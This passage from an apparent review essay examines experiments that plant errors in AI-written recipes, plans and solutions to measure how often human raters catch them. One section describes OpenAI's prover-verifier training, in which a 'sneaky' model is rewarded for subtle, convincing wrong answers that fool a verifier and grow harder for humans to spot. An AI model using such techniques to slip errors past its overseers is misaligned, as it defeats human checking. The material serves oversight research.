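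A fall in rejections can likewise come from either source. The 14 AI judges in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) rejected wrong answers 12.5 to 13.8 percentage points less often when the answers came with a plausible explanation. The researchers therefore calculated the changes in d′ and c separately.

The formulas break down when a rater catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is infinite at 0 and 1. Peh and colleagues use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of errors caught and 1 to the total number of errors, and likewise adds 0.5 to the number of false alarms and 1 to the number of clean procedures. A rater who judges five flawed and five clean procedures perfectly then has an H of 5.5/6 and an F of 0.5/6, which gives a d′ of 2.77. A perfect score on 20 of each gives 3.96. The second figure is higher because the test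 is longer, so d′ can't be used to compare perfect scorers from tests of different lengths.

A more basic problem with d′ arises if suspicion varies more among flawed procedures than among clean ones. The two curves then have different widths, and d′ depends on a rater's readiness to object as well as on sensitivity. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* notes that unequal widths are consistently found in memory experiments and warns against relying on a single d′ for this reason. Planted errors probably vary in the same way, since some are glaring and others arouse no more suspicion than a clean procedure. The experimenter can instead ask raters how confident they are, calculate H and F at several levels of confidence, and plot H against F to get an ROC curve. Raters whose curves coincide are equally sensitive, whatever their thresholds.

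### One procedure, two side by side, or an announced search

Experimenters can put the same planted error in front of raters in three ways.

| Format | Question to the rater | Score from pure guessing | What a good score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One procedure alone | Is this correct, and if not, what is wrong? | Depends on how often the rater objects | Raters notice errors unprompted |
| Two side by side | Which of these is flawed? | 50% | Raters can tell the versions apart |
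| Announced search | There is an error here. Where is it? | 17% with six steps | Raters can find errors when they look |

Signal detection theory predicts that a rater will score higher when comparing two procedures side by side than when judging one alone, even with the same sensitivity. The rater picks whichever procedure seems more suspicious. The difference in suspicion between the two averages d′ and has a standard deviation of √2, so the chance of a correct choice is the share of a standard bell curve below d′/√2. With a d′ of 1.10, that is 78%. A rater with the same d′ who judges procedures one at a time can be right at most 71% of the time when half of them are flawed. Readiness to object no longer matters in a side-by-side test, because one version has to be wrong. A bias towards one of the two positions is still possible, as it was in *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), where people had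 to tell AI responses from human ones.

For planted errors, the advantage is probably much larger than the theory predicts. The flawed recipe and its original are identical except for the salt, so a rater who compares them side by side sees at once where the error is and only has to choose between 10 g and 17 g. Recchia and colleagues saw a similar effect with AI models, which missed some errors when given only the flawed solution, though a model could describe those errors when it also had the correct solution.

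In an announced search, raters are told that the text contains an error, so they don't have to judge whether it does. They keep reading until something looks wrong, even if it is a step they would normally accept. There are no error-free texts in the test, so it can't measure how often raters flag one by mistake. The score shows whether raters have the knowledge to find the error, which helps explain a low detection rate in an ordinary test. If raters find the salt error when told to look but miss it otherwise, they know enough about bread but aren't checking.

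A warning can affect some raters more than others. Partway through their study of medical exam questions, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the AI model had answered only 20% of the set correctly. The clinician who answered every question agreed with the model 69.1% of the time before the warning and 57.6% after it. Among the nine doctors who shared the other set of reviews, agreement barely changed, from 53.7% to 54.1%. The questions before and after the warning were different, so this is only rough evidence.

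Of the three formats, judging a single procedure without knowing whether it is flawed is the closest to ordinary rating work. Companies also ask raters to choose between two AI answers, but those answers usually differ throughout, and both may be wrong. Even the single-procedure format probably makes people more alert than usual. Ghosh and colleagues asked participants to write down any issues they found and offered a bonus for good feedback. Errors are also usually more common in an experiment than at work, which affects how carefully people look.

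### How many errors, how many raters and how much time

Planting several errors in one text yields more data from each reading, but it makes a rejection hard to interpret. If a recipe has three errors and a rater has a 40% chance of noticing each one independently, the rater will notice at least one 78% of the time. Both figures are correct detection rates, the first per error and the second per recipe. Finding one error may also make a rater more suspicious of the rest of the text, or lead the rater to stop reading. *MPBench* (2025), a test of AI models, treats finding the first error and finding all the errors as separate tasks.

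Ma and colleagues planted eight defects in one set of materials about employees' use of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, and five of the eight appeared in both the plan and the finished analysis. One of those five was removing everyone who hadn't used Copilot, which made it impossible to calculate how many employees had adopted it. Twelve participants raised this in the plan and five in the analysis, but only three raised it both times, for a total of 14 people. Some of the others may have thought raising it once was enough, so the five catches in the analysis may understate how many people saw the problem there. Planting one error per procedure and showing each rater only one version of that procedure avoids this ambiguity.

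With several raters per procedure, the experimenter can distinguish a hard error from an inattentive rater. The experimenter also has to choose how to combine their verdicts. Three raters like Ruth, working independently, would produce these rates:

| Rule for rejecting a procedure | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth alone objects | 60% | 20% | 1.10 |
| At least two of three object | 65% | 10% | 1.64 |
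| At least one of three objects | 94% | 49% | 1.55 |

Either way of combining three verdicts improves sensitivity, but the calculation assumes that the raters miss different errors, and they often miss the same ones. Two of the eight defects planted by Ma and colleagues were missed by all 20 participants, and a larger panel of similar people would probably have missed them too.

When raters have a time limit, a missed error is ambiguous, because the rater may never have reached the step that contains it. Ma and colleagues allowed 30 minutes for the plan and the analysis together. The limit should be close to the time raters have in their ordinary work, and the experimenter should record how far each rater got. The score should not reward speed. Peh and colleagues record candidates' times but leave them out of the score, because a person who passes on the AI's output unread will always finish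 first.

### How wide the uncertainty is

Twelve of Ma and colleagues' 20 participants noticed that the materials compared employees only by organisation, although the data also included job level. That is a detection rate of 60%, but another 20 people might easily have produced a different figure. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true rates that fit such a result. For an observed rate p among n raters, the 95% interval is

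[p + 1.96²/2n ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n + 1.96²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + 1.96²/n)

With p = 0.6 and n = 20, the interval is (0.696 ± 0.235) ÷ 1.192, or about 39% to 78%, so raters could be missing most such errors or catching more than three-quarters of them. The interval narrows to 50% to 69% for 60 out of 100, and to 55% to 65% for 240 out of 400. When nobody catches an error, as happened with two of the eight defects, the true rate could still be as high as 16% with 20 raters.

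Sensitivity is less certain still, because it depends on two estimated rates. If Ruth had judged only 20 flawed and 20 clean procedures, with the same H and F, the 95% interval for her d′ would run from roughly 0.3 to 1.9, or from barely better than chance to very good. Using few clean controls adds to the uncertainty. A rater with no false alarms on five clean controls could still have an underlying false-alarm rate of up to 45%, according to the method Peh and colleagues use for small samples.

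Pooling many judgements can make a result look more precise than it is. The 20 participants each had eight defects to catch, and together they caught 54 out of a possible 160, or 34%. The Wilson interval is 27% to 41%, but it treats all 160 chances as independent, even though some defects were much easier to catch than others (the number of catches per defect ranged from none to 14). An estimate of how often such people would catch other errors of this kind rests on a sample of only eight errors, which widens the interval to about 10% to 57%. An experimenter with a fixed budget will usually learn more by showing 40 different errors to five raters each than by showing five errors to 40 raters each.

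## Obvious and subtle errors

Ma and colleagues planted eight defects, and the number of catches per defect ranged from 0 to 14 out of 20, so a detection rate depends heavily on which errors the experimenter chose. If the errors are obvious, almost any group of raters will look careful. *Subtlety* is how hard an error is for a given kind of rater to notice. It is separate from the size of the planted change and from the harm the error would do.

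Subtlety depends on the rater because a professional baker may see at once that 17 g of salt is too much for a loaf, while somebody who has never baked has no reason to object. Designers of school and university exams have long dealt with the same issue. Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, point out that an exam question's difficulty is not a property of its text alone, since the same question can be hard for one group of students and easy for another. A standard formula, the Rasch model, expresses this by giving each person an ability θ and each question a difficulty β. The chance of a correct answer is

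P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β))

With planted errors, θ can stand for the rater's skill, β for the error's subtlety and P for the chance that the rater catches it. If the salt error has a β of 1, a home cook with a θ of 0 catches it 27% of the time and a baker with a θ of 3 catches it 88% of the time. The formula holds only if every rater finds the same errors hard, which is doubtful here. An accountant would probably notice a recipe that gives 2% of 500 g as 12 g, but miss a percentage taken of the wrong total. A baker might catch the second error but miss the first, because 12 g is an unremarkable amount of salt. Estimating subtlety separately for each kind of rater is therefore safer.

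### Six ways to spoil a loaf

Variants of the bread recipe show how far size, harm and subtlety can come apart.

| Change to the recipe | Harm to the loaf | What a rater needs in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 g of salt instead of 10 g | Inedible | Some experience of salting food |
| 17 g of salt, as 2% of the flour and water together | Too salty and slow to rise | Knowledge of baker's percentages or of the usual amount |
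| 11 g of salt instead of 10 g | Almost none | The original recipe, for comparison |
| No instruction to let the dough rise | Dense and heavy | A memory of the steps a bread recipe should have |
| Kneading moved to just before baking | Dense, because kneading pushes out the gas | An understanding of what rising does |
| "In a cold kitchen, shorten the rise" instead of "lengthen the rise" | Dense, but only in a cold kitchen | Knowledge that yeast works slowly in the cold |

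The recipe with 100 g of salt would do the most damage if anyone followed it, but hardly anyone would. The 17 g version does less damage to each loaf, and people are far more likely to bake it. Raters would miss 11 g more often than either, but plenty of bakers use that much, so it is hardly an error. An experimenter who ranked errors only by how rarely raters caught them would put 11 g first, even though low detection is evidence of subtlety only if the planted error is really an error.

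Omitting the rising step, unlike any of the changes to the salt, leaves every remaining sentence correct. A rater can't find the error by checking line by line, and has to compare the recipe with a remembered list of what belongs in one. Litvak's results with AI reviewers fit this, since all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. When the kneading is in the wrong place, each instruction is familiar and sensible, and the rater has to picture the dough at each step to realise that the last one undoes the work of the one before.

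A rater who tested the recipe in a warm kitchen could get a good loaf despite the reversed advice about cold kitchens. The harm depends on the user's circumstances, so the experimenter should record when the error matters.

In *An Empirical Analysis of Factual Errors in Human-Written Text* (2026), annotators sorted factual errors into three levels, which were those a reader can detect from the surrounding text, those that also require knowledge of the world, and those that remain difficult even with that knowledge. If a recipe calls for 17 g of salt in step 2 but lists 10 g in the ingredients, the error belongs at the lowest level, while an erroneous 17 g in both places belongs at the middle one. An experimenter can assign these levels before recruiting raters. However, the levels only describe what a rater would need to catch an error, and people often miss errors they have the knowledge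 to catch.

### Setting the level of subtlety

The easiest way to get errors of a chosen subtlety is to ask the language model for them. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tried this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model, in *Fakes of Varying Shades*. For each of 54 general-knowledge questions, they obtained a true answer, one with a "minor" fabrication that readers should not spot instantly and one with a "major" fabrication. They then asked 419 people to rate the answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), and counted a 1 or 2 as catching a fabrication. Participants who saw no warning caught 25% of the minor fabrications and 48% of the major ones. When every answer carried a notice that it might contain inaccuracies, the figures rose to 32% and 57%.

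People missed more of the errors that GPT-3.5 had written as minor, so the request worked. Participants saw some difference between true and false answers even where they caught fewer errors than the 40% that random clicking would have caught. Without the warning, they rated true answers 3.98 on average and minor fabrications 3.29, but they were too inclined to believe the answers to call the fabrications inaccurate.

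The major fabrications also differed from the minor ones in tone, not only in the size of the mistake. In one case the true answer was white. The minor version gave pale violet, and the major version gave brilliant neon green, with the claim that this was a closely guarded secret of the world's space agencies. A reader could reject the major version because of its tone without knowing the right colour.

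Another weakness is that "minor" has no fixed meaning. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, again found the expected order among people who saw no search results, with average ratings of 3.98 for true answers, 3.66 for minor fabrications and 3.01 for major ones. The gap between true answers and minor fabrications was about 0.3 points, down from 0.7 in the earlier experiment. The participants and prompts also differed, so newer models may not fully explain the change, but experimenters can't assume that two sets of "minor" errors are equally subtle. Participants were also least confident about their ratings of minor fabrications. People who enjoy analytical thinking rated major fabrications as less accurate than other people did, but there was no such difference for minor ones.

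Language models are generally poor judges of what people find difficult. Wang and colleagues asked several models to label questions from a large reading and writing test as easy, medium or hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 labelled only 4.6% of the hard questions as hard and 57% of them as easy, while the older GPT-4.1 labelled 43% of them as hard. Wang and colleagues suggest that the stronger models suffer from the curse of knowledge, in which someone who finds a problem easy can't see why others struggle. They advise caution in asking such models to write questions at a chosen difficulty. Telling a model to answer as a weak student helped it recognise hard questions, but usually made it worse at recognising easy ones.

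*Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 models' estimates of question difficulty with real students' results on four exams. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means a model ranked the questions exactly as the students' results did and 0 means the rankings were unrelated. GPT-5 reached only 0.34. Exam questions differ from planted errors, but a model that underestimates how hard a question is will probably also underestimate how hard its own error is to see. GPT-5 did something similar when it classed about four-fifths of the errors it had written for *FLAWS* as easy.

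An experimenter can instead limit how much of the text the model may change. This is easy to enforce, and it keeps the flawed version nearly identical to its clean control, so raters have few clues besides the error itself, such as clumsy rewriting. But a small edit doesn't guarantee a subtle error. Changing 10 g of salt to 100 g adds one character and produces the most obvious mistake in the table, while removing the rising step deletes a whole instruction but is much harder to notice.

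A third method is to show each flawed text to a checking model and keep only the errors it misses. This relies on the model's performance instead of its opinion about difficulty. But when Li and colleagues calculated difficulty from which models got which questions wrong, the correlation with students' results was between 0.13 and 0.39, depending on the exam. That is about as weak as the average model's stated estimates and worse than the best models'. On the medical licensing exam, more than 90% of the models correctly answered 70% of the questions that students found hardest. This filter would therefore discard many errors that people would have missed. It also goes out of date, as happened with the bugs that Recchia and colleagues kept because GPT-4 had overlooked them.

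Of these methods, only pretesting the errors on people measures subtlety as defined here, but it also takes the most effort. Li and colleagues used medical questions that had each been tried on more than 300 medical students, and Wang and colleagues write that reviewing new exam questions this way can take several months or even a year. The pretest raters must resemble the eventual raters but can't be the same people, because they would already have seen the errors.

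Small pretests can also make errors look subtler than they are. Suppose every error has a true detection rate of 50% and ten people see each one. By chance, three or fewer of them will catch a given error 17% of the time. An experimenter who tested 100 such errors and kept those with a detection rate of 30% or lower would keep about 17. These would seem subtle, but new raters would catch them about half the time. Experimenters can avoid this mistake by using the pretest only to choose the errors, then measuring their subtlety again on new people.

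### Training a model to be convincing and wrong

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) took the more ambitious approach of training a model to write subtle errors. They mainly wanted AI systems to write solutions that people could check, and part of their method was to have this model practise deceiving a checker.

One experiment used mathematical word problems for schoolchildren, with final answers that a program can check. One model, the prover, wrote worked solutions, and a second model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. Both came from the GPT-4 family, but in the main example the verifier's initial training used a thousandth as much computation as the prover's. The prover was randomly assigned one of two roles and rewarded for convincing solutions that were correct in the "helpful" role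 or wrong in the "sneaky" role. In the sneaky role, it was instructed to include a subtle flaw that changed the answer and told that an obvious flaw would bring negative feedback.

For each problem, the prover wrote a batch of solutions. The researchers subtracted the average verifier score of the batch from each solution's own score, which gives a relative score V′. In the sneaky role, the reward was:

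- V′ for a wrong solution with an above-average score
- −V′ for a correct solution with an above-average score
- −1 for any other solution, right or wrong

A wrong solution that scored 1.5 above the average earned 1.5, and a correct solution with the same score lost 1.5. A clumsy wrong solution lost 1, so the prover could not do well just by making mistakes. After each round, the researchers trained a fresh verifier on a mixture that included the latest solutions, then trained the prover against it. Tricks that worked in one round were less likely to work in the next, and the sneaky prover needed more and more training to find new ones.

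Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that prioritized being wrong. The sneaky prover's accuracy fell quickly, but its solutions became convincing more slowly. The two roles developed different styles, which a very small classifier could tell apart throughout training. A verifier can exploit such differences without learning any mathematics, just as a rater might reject a planted error because the sentence around it reads oddly. With the main reward, the small classifier separated the two roles almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did little better than guessing in the last.

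The flaws became subtler over the rounds. An early sneaky solution to a problem about leftover lemonade discusses the meaning of the word "lemonade" and speculates about the seller's relatives. In a later problem, Tom and Jerry share the cost of painting 1,150 square feet, and each gallon of paint covers 400 square feet and costs $50. The sneaky solution adds up the areas correctly but gives 1,150 ÷ 400 as 3.25 instead of 2.875. The remaining steps follow logically from that error, so Tom and Jerry buy four gallons instead of three and each pay $100 instead of $75.

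To measure this change, the researchers had GPT-4 score small portions of each sneaky solution for validity. The lowest score in a solution stayed very low in every round, so there was still a flaw that GPT-4 could detect. The average score rose, which means that the errors were becoming more localised and the rest of the solution sounder.

People also found the later solutions harder to judge. Ten contractors had one minute for each solution. They judged a fairly high share of the sneaky solutions correctly, but that share fell from round to round. Kirchner and colleagues call this pilot potentially flawed. The contractors saw the rounds in order over about a month, so tiredness or boredom in the later rounds could by itself have lowered their accuracy. Practice would have raised it, which could have hidden part of a real decline. Showing the rounds in random order would have avoided both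 problems.

The researchers did randomise the assignment of solutions in their main study. In it, 75 contractors made 15,983 judgements, with a limit of 45 seconds each, and no contractor worked for more than four hours. The study left out the sneaky solutions, so it can't confirm the pilot's result. It compared the helpful prover with the model before training and with a model trained only to reach the right answer. As the last model trained, its solutions became longer, worked through the same problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although the final answers were usually right. Contractors judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those of the model before training. Accuracy fell most on problems that the model could not solve reliably. The helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge over the rounds.

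A rater can therefore miss an error because it is well disguised or because the surrounding text is hard to follow. Experimenters studying subtlety would want to measure only how well an error is disguised, so they need to place errors in equally readable text to compare them fairly.

The helpful prover solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers, a drop that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax. Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid it in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* by dividing the work between two models. The solver is trained only to be right. The translator rewrites the solver's solution in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the same answer. With small open models, the solver answered 57.0% of test problems correctly and the translator 56.9%, compared with 22.3% for Kim and Lee's own version of the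 older method. That gap may exaggerate the new method's benefit, because their version of the older method did not let the prover reason before writing its proof, which they acknowledge could have lowered its score.

Kim and Lee's system also includes a sneaky translator, which receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one. Kirchner and colleagues' sneaky prover had to work out the right answer in order to avoid it. The translator's task is closer to that of an experimenter who plants an error in a procedure already known to be correct. The translator needed more training to find convincing wrong solutions in the second round than in the first, so the verifier had become harder to fool. Kim and Lee did not test any solutions on people, so the 2024 pilot is the only evidence from either project that training against a small verifier produces errors that people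 miss.

### Small changes to research plans

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a large collection of deliberately small errors, made up of 1,858 pairs of plans for machine-learning experiments. One plan in each pair describes an experiment from a published paper, and the other is the same plan with a flaw that undermines the result. A language model chose the flaw and then edited the text to include it. The median plan has about 1,050 words, and the median edit changed 2.0% of the text, or roughly 20 words. No edit changed as much as 10%.

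Ebadian and colleagues used language models to check each pair before accepting it. The models checked that the edit departed from the original paper and would change what an experimenter did, that a reader could find the flaw without consulting the paper, and that the wording didn't give it away. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which had written the flaws, also did most of this checking. The researchers then removed pairs that several models had found easy, which they treated as a separate step from checking validity.

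AI models chose the sounder plan in each pair. They saw every pair in both orders and got credit only if they were right both times. Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded on 77.9% of pairs, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Models were between 4 and 19 percentage points less accurate when they scored each plan separately instead of comparing the two, though separate scoring is closer to how raters usually see a procedure.

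The explanations given for the wrong choices show that noticing a change is different from recognising it as an error. In many cases, the model identified the relevant part of the plan but excused it, for example by calling the flawed method standard practice or repeating the plan's justification for it. Ebadian and colleagues call one common pattern "specificity as rigor", in which the model takes added detail as a sign of quality. One model identified that a plan leaked information it shouldn't have, but chose it because the leak was "explicitly disclosed which is preferable to an unspecified procedure". The mistake in the bread recipe is also in the added detail, since "Salt at 2% of the flour and water together, which comes to 17 g" is more specific than "10 g of salt" but wrong.

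Experts with graduate training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, with one expert per pair. Each expert saw the two plans side by side with the differences highlighted and chose the sounder one. The expert was then told which plan had the planted flaw and what the flaw was, and judged whether it was real and serious enough to make the original clearly better. The results varied with how many of three leading models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, had chosen correctly in both orders.

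| Leading models that chose correctly | Pairs in the collection | Pairs reviewed | Flaws upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 290 | 79 | 52 (66%) |
| One | 229 | 43 | 32 (74%) |
| Two | 376 | 47 | 44 (94%) |
| All three | 963 | 41 | 38 (93%) |

Reviewers upheld 66% of the flaws that all three models had missed, compared with about 93% of those that at least two had found. The samples are modest, but the 95% intervals, roughly 55% to 75% and 86% to 97%, do not overlap. Ebadian and colleagues weighted the results to match the whole collection and estimated that 86% of its flaws are valid. At the rates in the table, the 290 pairs that all three models missed make up 16% of the collection but contain about 39% of its doubtful flaws. Reviewers agreed in most of the cases they rejected that the edit had changed the experiment, but not that the change had made the experiment clearly worse.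 Some considered the altered plan a legitimate alternative.

Experts chose the original plan in 123 of the 210 pairs, or 59%, before learning which was which. This figure doesn't measure how often they would detect errors unaided, because they knew that one plan in each pair had been altered, they could see exactly where the two differed, and the sample contained a disproportionate number of pairs that the models had failed. Ebadian and colleagues used this stage to make the experts think about both plans before they judged the flaw, and warn against reading the result as human performance.

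### Why the hardest errors are often doubtful

Selecting for difficulty brings in doubtful errors because nobody can find a mistake that isn't there. Let q be the share of drafts that are not real errors, a the chance that the checker misses one of those and m the chance that it misses a real error. If the experimenter keeps only what the checker missed, the share that are not real errors becomes

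qa ÷ (qa + (1 − q)m)

Suppose that 10% of the drafted errors are not real errors, and that the filter keeps only drafts the checking model does not flag. If the model fails to flag 95% of the false errors and 30% of the real ones, then out of 100 drafts the filter keeps 27 real errors and nine or ten false ones, and the false share rises from 10% to 26%. With a better model that misses only 5% of the real errors, the filter keeps four or five real errors and the same nine or ten false ones, and the false share is 68%. Improving the checker therefore raises the share of false errors in the selected set unless the drafts improve too.

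The same arithmetic applies to a pretest on people. Two defects had a detection rate of zero among Ma and colleagues' participants, which could mean either that the defects were extremely subtle or that participants saw them and thought them unimportant.

Invalid errors can make the measured detection rate much too low. If only 66% of a set of hard errors are valid, raters who flag 40% of the set and none of the invalid errors have caught 40 ÷ 66, or about 61%, of the valid ones.

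One way to exclude doubtful errors is to keep only those that an expert recognises without being told which version is flawed. In *Tampered ML*, reviewers upheld 114 of the 123 flaws (93%) in pairs where they had already preferred the original plan, and called the other nine ambiguous. They upheld 46 of 73 where they had preferred the flawed plan, and six of 14 where they had been undecided. Keeping only the first group would remove most of the doubtful flaws, but also 52 of the 166 that reviewers upheld. Some of those 52 may have been upheld only because the reviewer had just read an explanation of the flaw. The others are the subtlest valid errors in the sample, since an expert failed to recognise them even with the altered words highlighted.

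## How often people catch errors planted in AI-written plans and edits

In experiments, people with no special training in the subject have caught between about a quarter and about four-fifths of the planted errors. Much of this variation seems to depend on what they had to know to notice the error and whether they checked anything outside the text.

Most of these experiments report *over-reliance*, which means accepting an AI's output when it is wrong. If each flawed output has one planted error and the rater either identifies it or accepts the output, over-reliance is the share of errors missed, so a detection rate of 40% means an over-reliance rate of 60%. Some researchers also study reliance in a looser sense, such as how much people will pay to use a tool that sometimes fails, but those results don't measure detection.

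### Plans with one bad step

Ghosh and colleagues ran their experiment on AI plans in July and August 2025 with 214 participants from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Most participants were in Britain, and the rest were in the United States. GPT-4o had written the plans and drafts for the five writing tasks in advance, so everyone saw the same text. For three tasks, the researchers told GPT-4o to put one error of a specified type into a six-step plan, then checked the results by hand.

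| Task | Kind of error | What is wrong with the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Report on user reviews of an app | Incorrect step | Step 5 calls for emphasising the positives, although many reviews are complaints |
| Summary of a council meeting for the mayor | Missing step | No step covers follow-up actions, which the task asked for |
| Short brief on a news article | Needless steps | Some steps are irrelevant to the brief |

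The draft always followed the plan, including its error, so comparing the two would not reveal it. In the first task, the well-written draft reports a "largely positive user experience" and supports it with favourable quotations. To find the error, participants had to go back to the reviews, where users repeatedly complain about reminders that vanish and notes that don't sync. Many people may not do this early on. In separate interviews with 12 people, five focused on the draft before the plan, and seven looked at the source material only after seeing the AI's output.

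The missing step is less clearly an error. The task asked for action items, but the council transcript covers a short hearing that ends in a vote and contains few, if any, obvious follow-up actions. A participant could reasonably have thought that nothing important was missing.

Participants wrote down what needed improving, or "No feedback" if they had nothing to add. The researchers then compared each response with the list of planted errors. The accuracy score covers both flawed and clean outputs, and rejecting a clean output counts as under-reliance.

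GPT-4o's drafts also had faults that the researchers had not planted, so under a strict reading of the scoring rules, a valid objection could count against a participant or earn no credit. One of the two clean controls, an essay for a meeting with a health ministry, cites a study through "the drug_importation_facts.md file", the name of the notes that came with the task. The council summary says which member introduced the motion and that the vote was unanimous, but the transcript doesn't establish either claim.

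Before writing their feedback, participants went through one of four review procedures:

- *No questions* (60 people): they clicked a button to proceed.
- *Assumptions* (45 people): they chose at least one step of the plan and identified what the AI had taken for granted in it, from a list or in their own words.
- *What-if* (50 people): they picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed.
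- *Both* (59 people): they answered the assumptions questions and then the what-if questions.

In the raw results, people who examined assumptions accepted flawed outputs least often, and people who answered what-if questions accepted them most often. Ghosh and colleagues compare the conditions by rank and by statistical test, but the test's effect size of 0.19 implies a gap of roughly 15 to 20 percentage points, unless participants in these two conditions accepted fewer than a fifth or more than four-fifths of the flawed outputs. No other difference in over-reliance was statistically significant, so the raw results don't establish that examining assumptions is better than reading the plan with no questions.

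The assumptions group also had the lowest under-reliance, though no difference in under-reliance was significant. If that pattern is real, the questions improved people's sensitivity.

A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that the assumptions questions hinted at the error. They were specific to each step, and GPT-4o had helped write the answer options. For the bad step in the app report, one option was that "highlighting positives maintains team confidence" and another was that a balanced view is more persuasive. These options more or less revealed the error to anyone who opened the question. The what-if questions used the same template for every task and contained no such hint. A fairer comparison would use assumptions questions written by someone who did not know where the error was.

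### Two analyses in opposite directions

Each participant judged five outputs, and some people are more careful than others, so Ghosh and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and tasks. Unexpectedly, its estimates put the four conditions in the reverse order of the raw comparison.

| Review procedure | Rank in raw accuracy | Adjusted accuracy | Adjusted accuracy if right and wrong were swapped |
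|---|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 1st | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 2nd | 42% | 58% |
| No questions | 3rd | 52% | 48% |
| What-if | 4th | 58% | 42% |

The adjusted results are inconsistent with the raw ones, although the paper describes them as consistent. The statistical model's outcome was probably coded backwards, with 1 standing for a wrong response. Three other details fit this explanation. In the raw data, participants were less accurate on flawed outputs than on clean ones, but the model shows the reverse. In the model, people who are open to changing their minds are also less accurate, which would be surprising. And in places the authors interpret a low value in the model as a lower chance of being *incorrect*, which makes sense only if the coding is reversed.

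A coding mistake may not explain everything. Swapping right and wrong puts the assumptions group 25 percentage points ahead of the what-if group, but the raw test implies an accuracy gap of at most 13 points. The reported p-value for the difference between the assumptions group and the no-questions group also varies, from 0.002 in one part of the appendix to 0.33 in another. Someone would need to rerun the model on the original data to settle this.

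For now, the raw comparison is the better guide because it involves only counting. It supports the narrow conclusion that people who examined assumptions missed fewer of these three errors than people who answered what-if questions. It is still unclear whether examining assumptions works better than ordinary reading, because the model's result depends entirely on which way the outcome was coded.

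The adjusted accuracy of people who reviewed the outputs without questions hardly depends on the coding. It is 52% under one coding and 48% under the other, so they were right about half the time, compared with 40% for approving everything. Since participants did worse on flawed outputs than on clean ones, those without questions probably caught fewer than half of the planted errors.

Participants rated the combination of both kinds of question as the most helpful, but it did not significantly reduce over-reliance compared with any other procedure.

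### Neatly organised reasoning

*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) reports a similar mismatch. The researchers had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six formats, including a bare answer, ordinary step-by-step reasoning, a plan followed by its execution, and a series of smaller subproblems. The problems came from existing tests of school arithmetic, logic, and factual questions that require several pieces of information.

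The researchers kept only problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, because formats are hard to compare if some contain more mistakes than others. Of 140 candidates, 27 qualified. The researchers then planted errors in the solutions to nine of these, which produced 42 flawed solutions with one error each, and checked every one by hand. Each error was either a wrong calculation or a premise that contradicted the problem or an earlier step. Participants had to say where the error was and then choose its type from five options, three of which were never correct. This helps to separate people who understood the error from those who only suspected there was one.

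The 50 participants preferred the formats with a plan or subproblems, but they were better at finding and locating errors in plain step-by-step reasoning. They also raised more false alarms on correct solutions in the preferred formats, which they trusted highly and showed little willingness to check. Headings and subproblems can make a solution look organised without making individual steps easier to verify.

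The comparison is preliminary, with only 50 people spread over six formats and three kinds of problem. For the factual questions, the researchers could plant clean errors in only two formats, subproblems and reusable templates, so that part of the test doesn't cover plain step-by-step reasoning.

*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025), which also compares ways of presenting worked arithmetic, uses a set of 450 flawed explanations, 50 for each of nine kinds of error, and only 50 correct ones as controls. A rater who called every explanation in the set wrong would be right 90% of the time, so the set is better suited to comparing kinds of error than to measuring overall accuracy.

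### False facts in a travel email

*Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) introduced InkSync, a text editor in which a language model suggests changes and the writer accepts or dismisses each one. In the experiment, American office workers used InkSync to adapt a travel agency's email to a customer and a destination.

In a first study, the researchers looked for mistakes in 192 finished emails, most edited with AI help. They found minor factual errors in 28% and major ones in 12%, such as recommending a swim at Iguazu Falls, where swimming is not allowed. These errors were not planted, and the researchers used some of the major ones as examples when they prepared the second study.

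In that study, 35 people wrote about Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers chose because Americans were unlikely to know them well. The researchers alternated between giving the model normal instructions and telling it to introduce subtle factual errors, so about half of its suggestions were false. One example was the claim that sushi was invented in New York. Each participant edited one email without fact-checking tools and then another with two. One tool warned the writer when a suggestion added new information, and the other offered internet searches to verify it.

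| | Without checking tools | With checking tools |
|---|---|---|
| False suggestions per person | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| False suggestions accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share of false suggestions kept out | 23.4% | 43.5% |

Without the tools, more than three-quarters of the false suggestions ended up in the email. The tools nearly doubled the share that people kept out, but most false suggestions still got through. One reason is that participants started only about one check for every three suggestions, an average of 2.1 checks for 6.2 suggestions. They also had only six minutes for each email, and each check took an average of 44 seconds.

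A third task added an audit, in which each participant received an email that somebody had already edited. All the AI-written passages were marked, and the participant had to label each one as verified, incorrect or uncertain. When an email had gone through both the checking tools and an audit, people had kept out or flagged 73% of the false suggestions. The auditor had to examine every marked passage, while a writer could accept one with a click.

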